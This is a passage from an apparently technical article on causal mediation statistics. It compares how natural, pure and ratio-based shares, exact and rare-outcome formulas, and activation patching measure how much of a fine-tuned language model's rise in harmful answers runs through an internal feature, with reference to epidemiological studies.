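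The gap is small here, but other reasonable choices make it much larger. Using the pure indirect effect as the numerator gives the feature a share of 69.3% on the rate scale and 65.8% on the log-odds scale. All four shares are calculated without approximation from the same four average rates (33.0%, 54.5%, 63.6% and 77.2%).

### Repairing one model or altering the other

Returning the feature to its old frequency in the fine-tuned model lowers the harmful rate from 77.2% to 54.5%. This drop of 22.6 points is the natural indirect effect. The pure indirect effect is the 30.6-point rise, from 33.0% to 63.6%, that results from giving the original model the feature at its new frequency.

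In both cases, the feature goes from being active on 10% of prompts to 60%, but it raises the chance of a harmful answer more in the original model. There, the chance rises from 26.9% without the feature to 88.1% with it, a gain of 61.2 percentage points. In the fine-tuned model, it rises from 50.0% to 95.3%, a gain of 45.3 points. Because the feature is active on an extra half of the prompts, it adds half of each gain to the overall rate of harmful answers, which is 30.6 points using the original model's gain and 22.6 using the fine-tuned model's.

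The difference between the two effects is the mediated interaction, which is about −8 points here, or −18% of the total effect. It is negative because rates flatten near 100%. The fine-tuned model already gives harmful answers half the time with the feature off, so the feature has little room to add more.

Mediated interaction can also reflect how a mechanism actually works, as with the drug that works only alongside aspirin. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) gives another example, in which inflammation from acid reflux can lead to cancer of the oesophagus only if the reflux continues, because otherwise the damage heals.

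In such cases, the interaction appears on every scale, because an effect of zero is zero on all of them. In the running example, by contrast, the feature raises harm in both models with the same coefficient of 3, and the −8 points come from the shape of the logistic curve. A mediated interaction in percentage points therefore doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning changed how the model uses the feature.

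A single paper can include two definitions of the share that give different results. *Mediation analysis for logistic regression with interactions*, which applies these methods to a marker in eye disease, considers the difference method on the log-odds scale and a pure indirect share. The pure indirect share multiplies the change in the mediator's frequency by the mediator's effect among the *untreated*, then divides by the total effect on the probability scale. In the running example, the difference method gives 48.0% and the pure indirect share is 69.3%.

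### The same coefficients when harm is rare

We can test whether these disagreements fade when harm is rare, as the approximation error does, by lowering the intercept from −1 to −7 and leaving everything else unchanged. The harmful rate now rises from 0.26% to 2.94%, and even the fine-tuned model with the feature on gives harmful answers only 4.7% of the time. The approximate log-odds share is still 59.3%, which is now close to the exact share of 59.8%.

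| Scale | Intercept −1, natural | Intercept −1, pure | Intercept −7, natural | Intercept −7, pure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates | 51.3% | 69.3% | 83.8% | 31.8% |
| Log-odds | 53.8% | 65.8% | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| Logarithm of the rate | 40.9% | 77.3% | 59.6% | 59.9% |

On the rate scale, the gap between the two shares has grown. The natural indirect effect is now 83.8% of the rise in harmful answers and the pure indirect effect is 31.8%, whereas previously the pure indirect effect was larger.

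When harm is rare, the logistic curve is nearly exponential, so effects multiply. The feature's change in frequency multiplies the harmful rate by about 4.2 in either model. In the original model, this change adds 0.85 points to a rate of 0.26%. In the fine-tuned model, it adds 2.25 points because the direct effect has already raised the rate to 0.70%. The difference, +1.4 points, is the mediated interaction, which is more than half of the total effect of 2.7 points.

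Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the order no longer matters. The natural and pure shares therefore nearly agree in the lower two rows of the table.

The natural and pure shares can also agree on the rate scale but differ on the log-odds scale. With an intercept of −2, the feature raises the harmful-output rate by the same number of percentage points in the original model as in the fine-tuned one, so both shares are 67.1% on the rate scale. On the log-odds scale, the natural share is 61.1% and the pure share is 70.4%.

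Lupparelli, Nuti and colleagues (2026), in *Regression-based approach for natural direct and indirect relative risk*, caution that effects measured as rate differences, risk ratios and odds ratios can differ substantially when the outcome isn't rare. A rare outcome brings the risk ratio and the odds ratio close to each other, but not to the rate difference. Rarity justifies the approximate formula for log-odds effects, but the resulting 59.3% is still off by more than 24 points as a share of the extra harmful answers.

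### Shares built from ratios

A third common definition starts from ratios and converts them back into something like a share of the rate change. Let D be the direct effect as a ratio and I the indirect effect as a ratio. The share is

D(I − 1) / (D·I − 1)

Suppose the original harmful rate is r. The direct effect multiplies it by D, and the indirect effect multiplies the result by I, so the final rate is r·D·I. The total rise is r·(D·I − 1), of which the indirect effect contributes r·D·(I − 1). Dividing the indirect effect's contribution by the total rise cancels r and gives the indirect share, D·(I − 1)/(D·I − 1).

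If D and I are risk ratios, the formula gives exactly the natural indirect share on the rate scale, however common the outcome is. In the running example, D is 1.65 and I is 1.42, and the formula gives 51.3%.

The formula can misstate the share when D and I are odds ratios, which logistic regression produces. VanderWeele gives the formula with odds ratios only for rare outcomes. When outcomes are common, odds ratios and risk ratios differ greatly. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* cites a trial of subsidies for rapid malaria tests, in which 73.8% of people with a fever got tested when offered a subsidy, compared with 51% of those not offered one. The risk ratio is 1.45 and the odds ratio is 2.7.

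With odds ratios, the formula gives the feature's share of the rise in *odds*. In the running example, the odds of a harmful answer rise from 0.49 to 1.20 through the direct effect, then to 3.38 through the feature. The second step is much larger, so the share is 75.5%, even though the feature accounts for only 51.3% of the rise in harmful answers.

An analyst who also takes the odds ratios from the rare-outcome approximation gets D = 2.72 and I = 4.28, and a share of 83.8%. This error is far larger than the one the approximation causes in the log-odds share. Using odds instead of rates adds 24 percentage points, and approximating the odds ratios adds another 8, which is the only part the exact formula would remove.

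The share of the change in odds depends on which outcome the analyst counts. It is 75.5% for harmful answers and 31.0% for harmless ones, even though both calculations use exact odds ratios. The rate-scale share is 51.3% either way.

Published risk ratios show how much the definition matters in real data. Lupparelli and colleagues studied 385 people in Flanders who had been through a divorce, to see how far anxious attachment during the relationship led to unwanted pursuit of the ex-partner through two mediators, negative feelings at the break-up and who had initiated it. The direct risk ratio was 1.372 and the indirect one 1.217. The formula above gives a share of 44% of the rise in risk, while dividing the logarithms gives 38%. In their model the mediators multiply the risk by the same factor whether or not the person was anxiously attached, so the pure indirect effect would be 32% of the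 rise. The data give no reason to prefer any one of these shares.

### Shares below 0% and above 100%

When the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, as with the birth-control pill, the share is below 0% or above 100% whether the effects are measured in rates, log-odds or logarithms of rates. All three rise and fall together, so an effect that is negative on one scale is negative on the others. But switching between the natural and pure versions can change the signs, because the feature might raise harm in one model and lower it in the other.

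Sampling error also pushes some estimates below 0% or above 100%. In *Estimation and Inference for the Mediation Proportion*, Nevo, Liao and Spiegelman (2017) compared 559 nurses who had breast cancer before menopause with 1,727 who did not. They estimated how much of the effect of several risk factors runs through mammographic density, the amount of dense tissue on a breast scan. The estimated share was −16% for age at first menstruation and 78% for body mass index at age 18, the latter with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 150%.

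The evidence for mediation was strong despite the wide interval. When Nevo and colleagues tested the indirect effect of body mass index directly, the p-value was below one in ten million. Testing the same hypothesis through the share gave a p-value of 0.03. The share is much less certain because its denominator, the total effect, is also an uncertain estimate.

When the total change in the harmful rate is small, a small error in measuring it can greatly change the share. Suppose fine-tuning truly raises the harmful rate by 3 points and 1.5 of those points run through a feature, so the true share is 50%. If the researcher measures the feature's contribution perfectly but underestimates the total by 2 points, the calculated share is 150%. If the researcher overestimates the total by 2 points, it is 30%. In the running example, where the total is 44.1 points, the same two errors would give shares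 of 53.7% and 49.0%.

Simulations by Nevo and colleagues show the same pattern. In one set of datasets with a rare outcome and a true share of 50%, the average confidence interval was 95 percentage points wide when the total effect was an odds ratio of 1.25, and 29 points wide when it was 2. Epidemiologists usually look for mediators only after finding a clear total effect, which avoids the worst cases. Nevo and colleagues add that the later analysis should account for this selection, but they leave the method to future work.

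Tsai, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Testing of complete causal mediation and its applications*, propose a version that always falls between 0 and 100%. It divides the size of the indirect effect by the sum of the sizes of both effects, ignoring their signs. For the pill, with a direct effect of +10 points and an indirect effect of −8, that gives 8/18, or 44%. But this is no longer a share of the total effect, and a reader who saw only the 44% would assume that the pathway causes thrombosis when it prevents some. Reporting the two effects separately, as +10 and −8, is simpler and loses no information.

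Tsai and colleagues tested a narrower question, whether a mediator carries the *whole* of an effect. Researchers often conclude that it does when the indirect effect is statistically significant and the direct effect isn't. But a real direct effect can miss significance because the study is too small. In one of their simulations with a modest direct effect, this rule correctly classified mediation as partial in only 29.7% of the datasets. It did much better with an added threshold for the share, calculated after dividing each effect by its standard error.

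### The case for each scale

Rates are the right scale for counting harm. In 10,000 responses from the rare-harm example, the fine-tuned model gives about 294 harmful answers and the original about 26. Returning the feature to its old frequency would prevent about 225 of the 268 extra harmful answers, which is the 83.8% share. The log-odds share of 59.8% doesn't measure the fraction of extra harmful answers prevented.

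A developer may be unable to restore the old frequency, though, and may have to switch the feature off. For this case, VanderWeele describes the proportion eliminated, which subtracts the controlled direct effect (the effect with the mediator fixed at one value) from the total effect, then divides by the total effect. In the running example, fine-tuning raises harm by 23.1 points when the feature is off in both models, so switching it off eliminates 47.7% of the total effect. In the rare-harm version, it eliminates 94.2%. VanderWeele considers controlled direct effects often more relevant to policy than natural ones, because they describe an intervention somebody could carry out.

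The drawback of rates is that a share measured on one set of prompts may be a poor guide to the share on another. Going from a benchmark of harmful requests to ordinary traffic is roughly equivalent to moving the intercept from −1 to −7. This raises the natural share from 51.3% to 83.8% on the rate scale but only from 53.8% to 59.8% on the log-odds scale, which is a good argument for log-odds. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a set of guidelines for medical trials, notes more generally that relative measures tend to be more stable across baseline risks. But the stability in the example depends on the regression coefficients being the same for both kinds of prompt, which a researcher would have to check.

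Log-odds also suit additive modelling, because logistic regression adds its terms on that scale. Their weakness, besides non-collapsibility, is that few people want to know about odds. Even Nevo and colleagues, who define the share on the regression model's scale, say that the odds ratio is typically not the quantity of interest.

Analysts can also easily report effects on such a scale by accident. *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis* (Odediran and Obeng-Gyasi, 2026) compared methods that fit a probit model, whose raw predictions are on an unbounded scale like that of log-odds. Effects computed from the raw predictions were 3.4 to 3.8 times the true differences in probability. They had plausible signs and the right order of size, so nothing in the output revealed the mistake. Converting each prediction to a probability before averaging avoids it.

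Lupparelli and colleagues argue for risk ratios, which avoid non-collapsibility. The direct and indirect risk ratios multiply to give the total risk ratio exactly, at any outcome rate. If the outcome model is log-linear, the mediator is normally distributed and there are no interactions, both ratios are also the same for every kind of person in the study, unlike odds ratios from a logistic model.

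A log-linear model without an interaction term fits common outcomes badly because it has to use the same ratio for fine-tuning's effect whether the feature is on or off. In the running example, fine-tuning multiplies the harmful rate by 1.86 with the feature off and by 1.08 with it on. The ratio with the feature on could not be 1.86, because the rate is already 88.1% before fine-tuning, and multiplying that by 1.86 gives more than 100%.

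An analyst can avoid that problem by fitting a logistic model, averaging its predicted rates and then taking risk ratios. But shares based on the logarithms of those ratios still depend on which outcome the analyst counts. In the running example, the feature's share is 40.9% for harmful answers and 64.0% for harmless ones.

The trial guidelines recommend reporting both absolute and relative effects for every yes-or-no outcome, partly because relative effects alone can make a small change in a rare outcome look large. The equivalent for a mediated share is to publish the four average rates, which readers can use to calculate the natural or pure share on any of these scales.

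## How large the error is in simulations and re-analysed health studies

The rare-outcome approximation overstates the feature's share by 5.5 percentage points in the running example, but one invented example can't show how large the error usually is. Statisticians have measured the error by simulating datasets with known true effects and by applying both formulas to the same health data. Shares below are on the log-odds scale unless stated otherwise.

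### Choosing the true share first

Cheng and colleagues simulated all four combinations of a continuous or yes-or-no mediator with a continuous or yes-or-no outcome. For the yes-or-no outcomes, they chose a total effect (an odds ratio of 1.2, 1.5 or 2) and a true share (5%, 20% or 50%), then solved for regression coefficients to match. They generated 5,000 datasets for each setting and recorded the median error as a percentage of the true value, so an error of 10% in a share of 50% is five percentage points. They also recorded coverage, the percentage of datasets in which the 95% confidence interval contains the true value, which should be about 95%.

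The simulations compared the two formulas at baseline outcome rates from 1% to 50%, using 20,000 observations per dataset to keep sampling error small. With an on-off mediator, the approximation worked well when the baseline rate was below about 5%. Above that, the reported errors in the indirect effect and the share were usually greater than 10%. The exact formula was accurate except when the baseline rate was 1% and the total effect was small, where even 20,000 observations contained only about 200 cases (people with the outcome).

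That summary treats the indirect effect and the share together, but the share can be much less wrong. Cheng and colleagues' mediator is on for 20% of unexposed people and 38% of exposed people. Putting one of their settings into the formulas, with a total odds ratio of 2 and a true share of 50%, gives these results before any sampling error:

| Baseline outcome rate | Overstatement of the indirect effect | Approximate share (true share 50%) |
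|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 48.7% |
| 30% | 33% | 52.8% |
| 50% | 75% | 60.3% |

The approximation also overstates the direct effect, by 12% to 19%, which offsets part of the error in the share. In this setting, 5% is a cautious cutoff for the share and a better guide for the indirect effect.

With a continuous mediator, the approximate share was off by less than 1% at every outcome rate, total effect and true share that Cheng and colleagues tried, because both effects are too large by nearly the same factor. The indirect effect was still biased. When the true share was 50%, its error grew with the outcome rate and its coverage fell rapidly, but the error was negligible when the true share was 10%. The stretching factor D from the probit argument explains the difference. With a total odds ratio of 2, a 10% share corresponds to a mediator coefficient of about 0.17, which makes D almost exactly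 1. A 50% share corresponds to a coefficient of about 1, so D is about 1.18 and the approximation overstates the indirect effect by about 18%.

Cheng and colleagues then tested cases where the mediator is not normally distributed with constant variance. Moderate skewness made little difference. They also report little bias when the mediator's variance was up to three times as large in the exposed group. That result is hard to reconcile with the algebra, because the product formula ignores any effect of a change in the mediator's variance. With a rare outcome, their strongest setting would make that effect about as large as the effect of the shift in the mediator's mean.

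### The probit alternative

Gaynor and colleagues' probit formula instead gives biased estimates of the indirect effect when the outcome rate is low or very high. The rescaled probit curve approaches 0 and 1 faster than the logistic curve. At a log-odds of −1, the logistic probability is 26.9% and the probit probability is 26.6%, but at −4 they are 1.8% and 0.6%.

The probit formula's error can still be small when the starting rate is low. In the earlier continuous-mediator example, which started from a harmful rate of 4.4%, the probit formula overstates the indirect effect by about 8%, compared with 29% for the rare-outcome formula. The probit formula gives a share of 56.2%, and the exact share is 57.9%. The error is small here because fine-tuning moves the harmful rate into the range where the probit curve fits.

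In *A Framework for Mediation Analysis with Multiple Exposures*, Long, Irajizad and colleagues (2020) avoid both approximations. They draw random mediator values from the fitted mediator model, predict an outcome rate for each value and average the rates. *Statistical Mediation Analysis for Models with a Binary Mediator* also suggests simulating when outcomes are common, because this gives effects as differences in rates.

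### How many cases a share needs

The exact formula removes the approximation error but leaves the sampling error, which is often larger. In Cheng and colleagues' simulations with a 3% baseline rate, the estimated share was usually off by more than 30% of its true value in datasets of 1,000 observations or fewer. With 500 observations, or about 15 expected cases, the error sometimes exceeded 70%. The error came close to zero only with 5,000 observations or at least 200 cases. Estimating the indirect effect alone required about 1,000 observations.

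The bootstrap, which recalculates the share on many resampled copies of the data, gave satisfactory confidence intervals with about 5,000 observations or more. The delta method, a faster calculation that treats the estimate as normally distributed, needed 20,000 observations and 500 cases, or 5,000 observations and 150 cases if the total odds ratio was at least 1.5. In some smaller datasets, the delta method's 95% intervals contained the true share less than 80% of the time.

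Estimates of the share can vary widely even when the typical estimate is accurate. In simulations with a continuous outcome, 500 observations and a small total effect, the median estimate was within 4% of the true share, but the delta method's typical estimate of the variance was no more than 0.2% of the actual variance. A few datasets with an estimated total effect close to zero would explain this, because their estimated shares would be enormous.

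By these standards, a safety test of 1,000 responses with a 5% harmful rate has far too few harmful responses to give a useful estimate of the share. Tests with high harmful rates are more likely to give a useful estimate, but Cheng and colleagues compared sample sizes only at the 3% baseline, so their thresholds don't establish how many responses such a test needs.

### Errors that cancel, and errors that don't

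Samoilenko and Lefebvre simulated outcomes that were common in different groups, where a group is a combination of exposure and mediator. The mediator was present in 10% of unexposed people and 20% of exposed people, and each of their four scenarios had 1,000 datasets of 5,000 people. They report odds ratios, from which it is easy to calculate shares:

| Groups with a common outcome | Overall outcome rate | Total odds ratio, true | Total odds ratio, approximate | Share, true | Share, approximate |
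|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 2.27 | 2.29 | 5% | 6% |
| One of four | 8.3% | 5.10 | 7.25 | 23% | 22% |
| Two of four | 14.9% | 1.09 | 1.54 | 432% | 102% |
| All four | 39.6% | 1.79 | 2.16 | 28% | 38% |

In the scenario where the outcome was common in only one group, its rate was 50% among exposed people who had the mediator and between 3% and 8% in every other group. The approximation overstated the total odds ratio by 42%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value in only about a quarter of datasets. The share barely changed because the errors in the logarithms of the two effects were nearly proportional.

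The errors were much more damaging in the scenario with two common groups. There, the exposure directly lowered the outcome rate by 3.2 percentage points and raised it by 4.3 points through the mediator, for a net rise of 1.1. The true direct odds ratio was 0.75, but the approximation gave 0.99, which is practically no effect. An analyst using the approximation would conclude that the mediator carried the whole effect and would miss the protective direct effect. The true share of 432% looks absurd, but a reader can tell from it that the two effects oppose each other, which they could not tell from the approximate share of 102%.

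The exact estimates of these odds ratios were within 1.4% of the truth on average in every scenario.

### Data selected by outcome

Case–control studies select people by outcome, which adds another complication. In *An empirical evaluation of approximate and exact regression-based causal mediation approaches*, Caubet, L’Espérance and colleagues (2024) simulated such studies with equal numbers of cases and controls. They corrected for the selection with inverse probability weighting, which weights each record by the number of people it represents in the population. They then applied the approximate and exact formulas to the same weighted data.

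The table gives their results for an on-off mediator, using 1,000 datasets of 1,000 people each. The outcome is rare in every group in the mild scenario and common in the severe one. The effects are odds ratios, with the coverage of their bootstrap intervals in brackets. The shares come from the average odds ratios.

| Scenario and quantity | True value | Approximate | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: direct effect | 2.15 | 2.17 (93%) | 2.18 (93%) |
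| Mild: indirect effect | 1.05 | 1.05 (96%) | 1.05 (95%) |
| Mild: total effect | 2.25 | 2.27 (93%) | 2.28 (93%) |
| Mild: share | 5.7% | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Severe: direct effect | 3.02 | 3.87 (64%) | 3.06 (95%) |
| Severe: indirect effect | 2.21 | 1.84 (26%) | 2.24 (95%) |
| Severe: total effect | 6.69 | 7.10 (94%) | 6.77 (96%) |
| Severe: share | 41.8% | 31.1% | 42.1% |

In the severe scenario, the approximation overstated the direct effect and understated the indirect one. The total effect is the product of the two, so the errors largely cancelled and the total was nearly right. This limits the value of checking the approximation by comparing its total effect with one estimated without the mediator. A large gap indicates a problem, but the totals can agree closely even when the share is wrong.

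The estimated share was more accurate with a continuous mediator, as it was in Cheng and colleagues' simulations. In Caubet and colleagues' severe scenario for that type of mediator, the approximation overstated the total odds ratio by 23%, but it gave a share of about 69%, compared with a true share of 73%.

How the analyst corrects for the selection can matter more than the choice of formula. One alternative to weighting, advised by Valeri and VanderWeele, is to fit the mediator regression to the controls alone. In a scenario where the outcome was rare overall but common in some groups, the true share was 23%. The approximate formula gave 22% with weighting but less than 6% with the controls-only method. The exact formula gave 40% when applied to uncorrected data, because the regression coefficients were wrong.

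Weighting requires knowing how common the outcome is in the population. Caubet and colleagues found that the exact method's results changed little when that figure was up to 20% too high or too low, but it lost its advantage when the figure was far too low. Entering a rate of zero gives the cases no weight, which is equivalent to fitting the mediator regression to the controls alone.

### Re-analysed health studies

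The true share is unknown in real data, so a re-analysis can show only how much the estimate changes with the formula. Cheng and colleagues re-analysed MaxART, a trial in Eswatini that offered HIV patients early antiretroviral treatment instead of the standard of care. Early treatment improved retention in care, and they asked how much of that improvement ran through attending at least five clinic visits in the first six months. Of the 1,731 participants in the analysis, 396 (23%) were no longer in care after 12 months, well above the usual cutoff for a rare outcome.

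Adjusting only for the stage of the trial gave an approximate share of 40.8% and an exact share of 43.7%. Adjusting for a long list of patient and clinic characteristics gave 38.6% and 41.9%. The 95% confidence interval for the 41.9% estimate ran from 31% to 53%, so switching formulas changed the estimate by much less than the sampling uncertainty.

A larger doubt is that the mediator, visit adherence in the first six months, partly measures the outcome itself. Someone who left care in the third month would have missed the visit target and would also count as not retained, and no formula can separate adherence from retention afterwards.

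Samoilenko and Lefebvre re-analysed 6,197 pregnancies among women with asthma in Quebec to estimate how much of the effect of placental abruption (the placenta separating from the womb too early) on low birthweight runs through premature birth. The approximate formula, as implemented in a standard procedure of the statistics package SAS, gave a total odds ratio of 6.79. The exact formula gave 5.07, and a regression that left out prematurity gave 5.13. The share running through premature birth changed only from 58% to 61%. Measured as a difference in rates, 15 of the 20 percentage points ran through premature birth, or about 75%, so the choice of scale mattered far more than the choice of formula.

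Caubet and colleagues' own example used a rare outcome, invasive ovarian cancer, which has an annual incidence of 13.5 per 100,000. They compared 364 women in the Montreal area who had the cancer with 907 who didn't. Using oral contraceptives for ten years or more lowers the risk, and one hypothesis is that it does so by reducing the number of times a woman ovulates. Both formulas gave a direct odds ratio of 0.65, an indirect one of 0.88 and a total of 0.57, or an indirect share of 23%.

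The interval for that indirect effect ran from 0.65 to 1.20, so the data were compatible with no mediation. Caubet and colleagues then removed the interaction between contraceptive use and ovulation, which was far from statistically significant. The indirect odds ratio became 0.81, with an interval from 0.69 to 0.96. If the total effect stayed at 0.57, the share rose by about 14 percentage points, to about 37%. The choice of formula had not changed the share.

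### Why the real changes were smaller

The errors in the simulations and the re-analyses are closer in size than they seem. The simulation papers mostly report errors relative to the true value, and often for odds ratios. In relative terms, the approximate MaxART shares were 7% and 8% below the exact ones, not far below the 10% error that Cheng and colleagues describe as usual for common outcomes. Those errors look small because 8% of a 42% share is only about three percentage points. In the placental abruption data, the approximation overstated the total odds ratio by about a third, which is as large as many errors in the simulations, but this was not apparent from the share.

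Simulation designers also look for conditions that make a method fail. Samoilenko and Lefebvre set the outcome rate at 50% in one group and below 10% in the others. Caubet and colleagues' severe scenario had an indirect odds ratio above 2. A common outcome causes little error when the indirect effect is small, as in the Bosnian loan experiment. In another of Caubet and colleagues' scenarios, with a continuous mediator, the outcome rate was 27.6% overall and at least 23% in every group they checked, but the true indirect odds ratio was only 1.11, and the approximation gave the same value.

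Three health studies are too few to show how large the error typically is, especially since the outcome in one of them was so rare that the formulas were bound to agree. The severe simulations may be a closer comparison for a model's harmful outputs, because they combine common outcomes with strong mediators. In those simulations, the errors were about ten percentage points when the mediators were on-off.

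### What accurate arithmetic leaves open

In most of these simulations, the analyst fits the same kind of regression that generated the data. Cheng and colleagues assume no interaction between exposure and mediator and leave it out of their outcome model. One set of their tests adds a confounder, but the analyst has measured it and adjusts for it. Samoilenko and Lefebvre allow an interaction, as do Caubet and colleagues, but they too leave out hidden confounding. Under these conditions, an exact formula should recover the truth given enough data, so its good performance confirms that the algebra and software work but gives little evidence about whether the assumptions hold in a real study.

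An invented example shows how much larger the other kind of error can be. Suppose half of all prompts are provocative, and the feature has no effect on the answer. The feature is simply on more often for provocative prompts, which also draw more harmful answers:

| | Feature on, ordinary prompts | Feature on, provocative prompts | Harmful, ordinary prompts | Harmful, provocative prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
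| Original model | 5% | 15% | 10% | 50% |
| Fine-tuned model | 30% | 90% | 30% | 90% |

The true share is zero, because turning the feature on or off would change no answers. An analyst who hasn't recorded which prompts are provocative sees only that the fine-tuned model gives harmful answers 75% of the time with the feature on and 37.5% of the time with it off. From those records, the approximate formula gives the feature a share of 57.2% and the exact formula gives 60.6%. Both formulas overstate the share by more than 55 percentage points, although their results differ by less than four.

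## Experiments that replace activations inside a model

Both formulas failed on the provocative prompts because the analyst had only records. Someone with access to both models could have rerun the fine-tuned model with the feature set to its value in the original model on each prompt. No answer would have changed, so the share would have been zero, even if nobody had noticed which prompts were provocative.

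Activation patching makes such a run possible. It produces Y(1, M(0)), the label from the fine-tuned model with the feature as it was before.

### How a patch works

Most researchers patch between two prompts. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains the procedure with a grammar example. After "The manager", a model should prefer "is" to "are", and after "The managers" it should prefer "are". To measure how much one component contributes to the switch, a researcher takes four steps:

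1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the component's activation.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record an output score, such as the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is".
3. Run it on "The manager" again, but overwrite the component's activation with the saved one. Every later layer then computes from the altered value.
4. Subtract the score in step 2 from the score in step 3.

In step 3, the prompt is singular, but the component has the value it would have had with the plural prompt. This combination never occurs in an ordinary run of the model.

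For fine-tuning, the prompt stays the same and the two runs come from different models. The researcher runs the original model on a prompt and saves the activation, then runs the fine-tuned model on the same prompt and overwrites its activation. If the mediator is the position along a direction d (scaled to length 1), only that part should change:

patched activation = a₁ + (d·a₀ − d·a₁)·d

Here a₀ and a₁ are the activations in the original and fine-tuned models, and d·a is an activation's position along the direction d. The rest of the activation keeps its fine-tuned value.

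The fine-tuned model then writes its answer, and a judge labels it. Doing this for every test prompt gives the rate E[Y(1, M(0))], which would be 54.5% in the running example, apart from sampling error. Running each model unpatched gives the other two rates. The researcher can then calculate the mediated share by subtraction and division, on either the rate scale or the log-odds scale. This method uses no regression, so it needs neither the rare-outcome approximation nor the exact formula, however common harmful answers are.

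Patching also removes the need to assume cross-world independence, because each prompt supplies its own M(0). A patch moves a feature only as far as fine-tuning did, which avoids the problem that gave one steered feature a share of 177%.

The two models soon write different answers, so "the value the feature would have had" becomes ambiguous once the answer has begun. A researcher can patch only the prompt's tokens, which are the same in both models, or feed the fine-tuned model's answer so far to the original model and copy the activation at each new token. These two methods involve different mediators, which can have different shares of the effect.

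Fine-tuning may also change which direction represents a concept. If the fine-tuned model represents harmfulness along a slightly different direction, copying the position along the old direction transfers the wrong quantity. This differs from an interaction, where the direction keeps its meaning but later layers respond to it more or less strongly.

A share measured by patching between prompts also can't be used as a substitute for one measured by patching between models. If a researcher patches between a harmful and a harmless request, the total effect is the difference between the model's responses to those two requests. A feature could account for most of that difference but none of the change that fine-tuning caused.

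### The scale in the first language-model study

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this method to language models. They point out that with a language model, unlike with a patient, "we can manufacture outputs from the model under any conceivable interventions".

They studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

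If we ignore all words except "he" and "she", the ratio of their probabilities is the odds of "he", so the effect is an odds ratio minus one. This is neither the rate scale nor the log-odds scale. The same change is about 81 percentage points on the rate scale (from 12% to 93%) and about 4.6 on the log-odds scale. The paper's "natural indirect effect" is the pure indirect effect, because the experiment keeps the original sentence and gives the component its value from the changed one.

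Vig and colleagues repeated their analyses with other measures and found similar patterns, including in which attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) mattered most. But the effect sizes depended on the measure. On one set of sentences, the total effect in the largest GPT-2 was 8.9 times that in the smallest by the original measure, but 4.6 times when measured as a difference in probabilities.

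The scale may also explain one of their more surprising results. They patched the neurons of GPT-2 small one at a time, and the effects added up to 4.0. Patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that the neurons amplify one another's effects.

However, a gap this large could appear without any synergy on the log-odds scale. An effect of 112.3 means that the odds rose by a factor of 113.3, which has a natural logarithm of 4.7. If thousands of neurons each raised the log-odds slightly and these contributions added up, the separate proportional changes in the odds would also sum to about 4.7. The comparison is rough because the published figures are averages over many sentences and neurons in early layers affect those in later ones. Still, the scale alone could account for most of the shortfall, so dividing 4.0 by 112.3 does not show that the neurons separately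 carry under 4% of the effect.

### Patching in both directions

A researcher can put the original model's activation into the fine-tuned model, or the fine-tuned model's activation into the original. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that these two experiments measure different effects. Noising, their term for removing the changed activation from the run with the intervention, gives the natural indirect effect. Denoising, which adds that activation to the run without the intervention, gives the pure indirect effect. In fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model is clearly the run with the intervention. When comparing two prompts, the choice of which one counts as the intervention can be arbitrary, and reversing it swaps the two effects.

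The difference is the mediated interaction, and they derive a formula for it:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

The vector δ_M is the change the intervention makes to the mediator's output, and δ_B is the change it makes to everything that reaches later layers without passing through the mediator. H̄ is the average curvature of the output measure (how quickly its slope changes) over the region between the four runs. The interaction is therefore at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature in that region. If the output measure is linear in the activations, the interaction is zero however far they move.

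In the running example, the log-odds are −1 + X + 3M. This is linear in X and M, so the interaction for any single prompt is zero on the log-odds scale. The interaction of −8 points found earlier arises because the conversion from log-odds to probabilities is nonlinear.

The formula requires a smooth output measure, such as a logit difference or a probability. A yes-or-no label jumps between two values, so it has no curvature for the formula to use. With labels, a researcher can still calculate the interaction by patching in both directions and subtracting one effect from the other.

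In real models, the interaction can be large enough to change which components look important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each effect and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. It was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium for indirect object identification, where the model reads a sentence that mentions two people and repeats one name, and should finish it with the other name. The lowest correlation was 0.10, for a number-comparison task in GPT-2 XL.

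The choice of contrasting prompt explains much of this variation. In GPT-2 small, the correlation for the names task was 0.919 when the contrasting prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it removed the repetition. A bigger change to the prompt changes both the mediator and the rest of the model more, so the two can interact more. Vig and colleagues saw little interaction among attention heads because their prompts for that experiment differed by one pronoun. Fine-tuning can change activations throughout a network, so there is no reason to expect the interaction to be small.

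One head in the names task had a pure indirect effect of 2.575 on the logit difference and a natural indirect effect of 0.294. Its share would be almost nine times as large using the pure indirect effect as using the natural one, even though both effects come from exact patching.

Backup mechanisms can produce such gaps. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, replaced the output of single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model and found that a later layer often compensated for part of the loss. Suppose that fine-tuning switches on two features and that either one is enough to make an answer harmful. Restoring one feature to its original state in the fine-tuned model changes nothing, because the other still makes the answer harmful, so each has a natural share of 0%. Switching on either feature in the original model produces all the harm, so each has a pure share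 of 100%. Mueller warns that patching components one at a time systematically misses such redundant causes. Patching both features together gives a natural share and a pure share of 100%.

Patching a group of components can also have a larger effect than patching all of them. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the 26 heads thought to perform the names task, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, so the 26 heads account for 129% of the total effect. The other heads help the model when those 26 are working but push it towards the wrong name when those 26 are patched.

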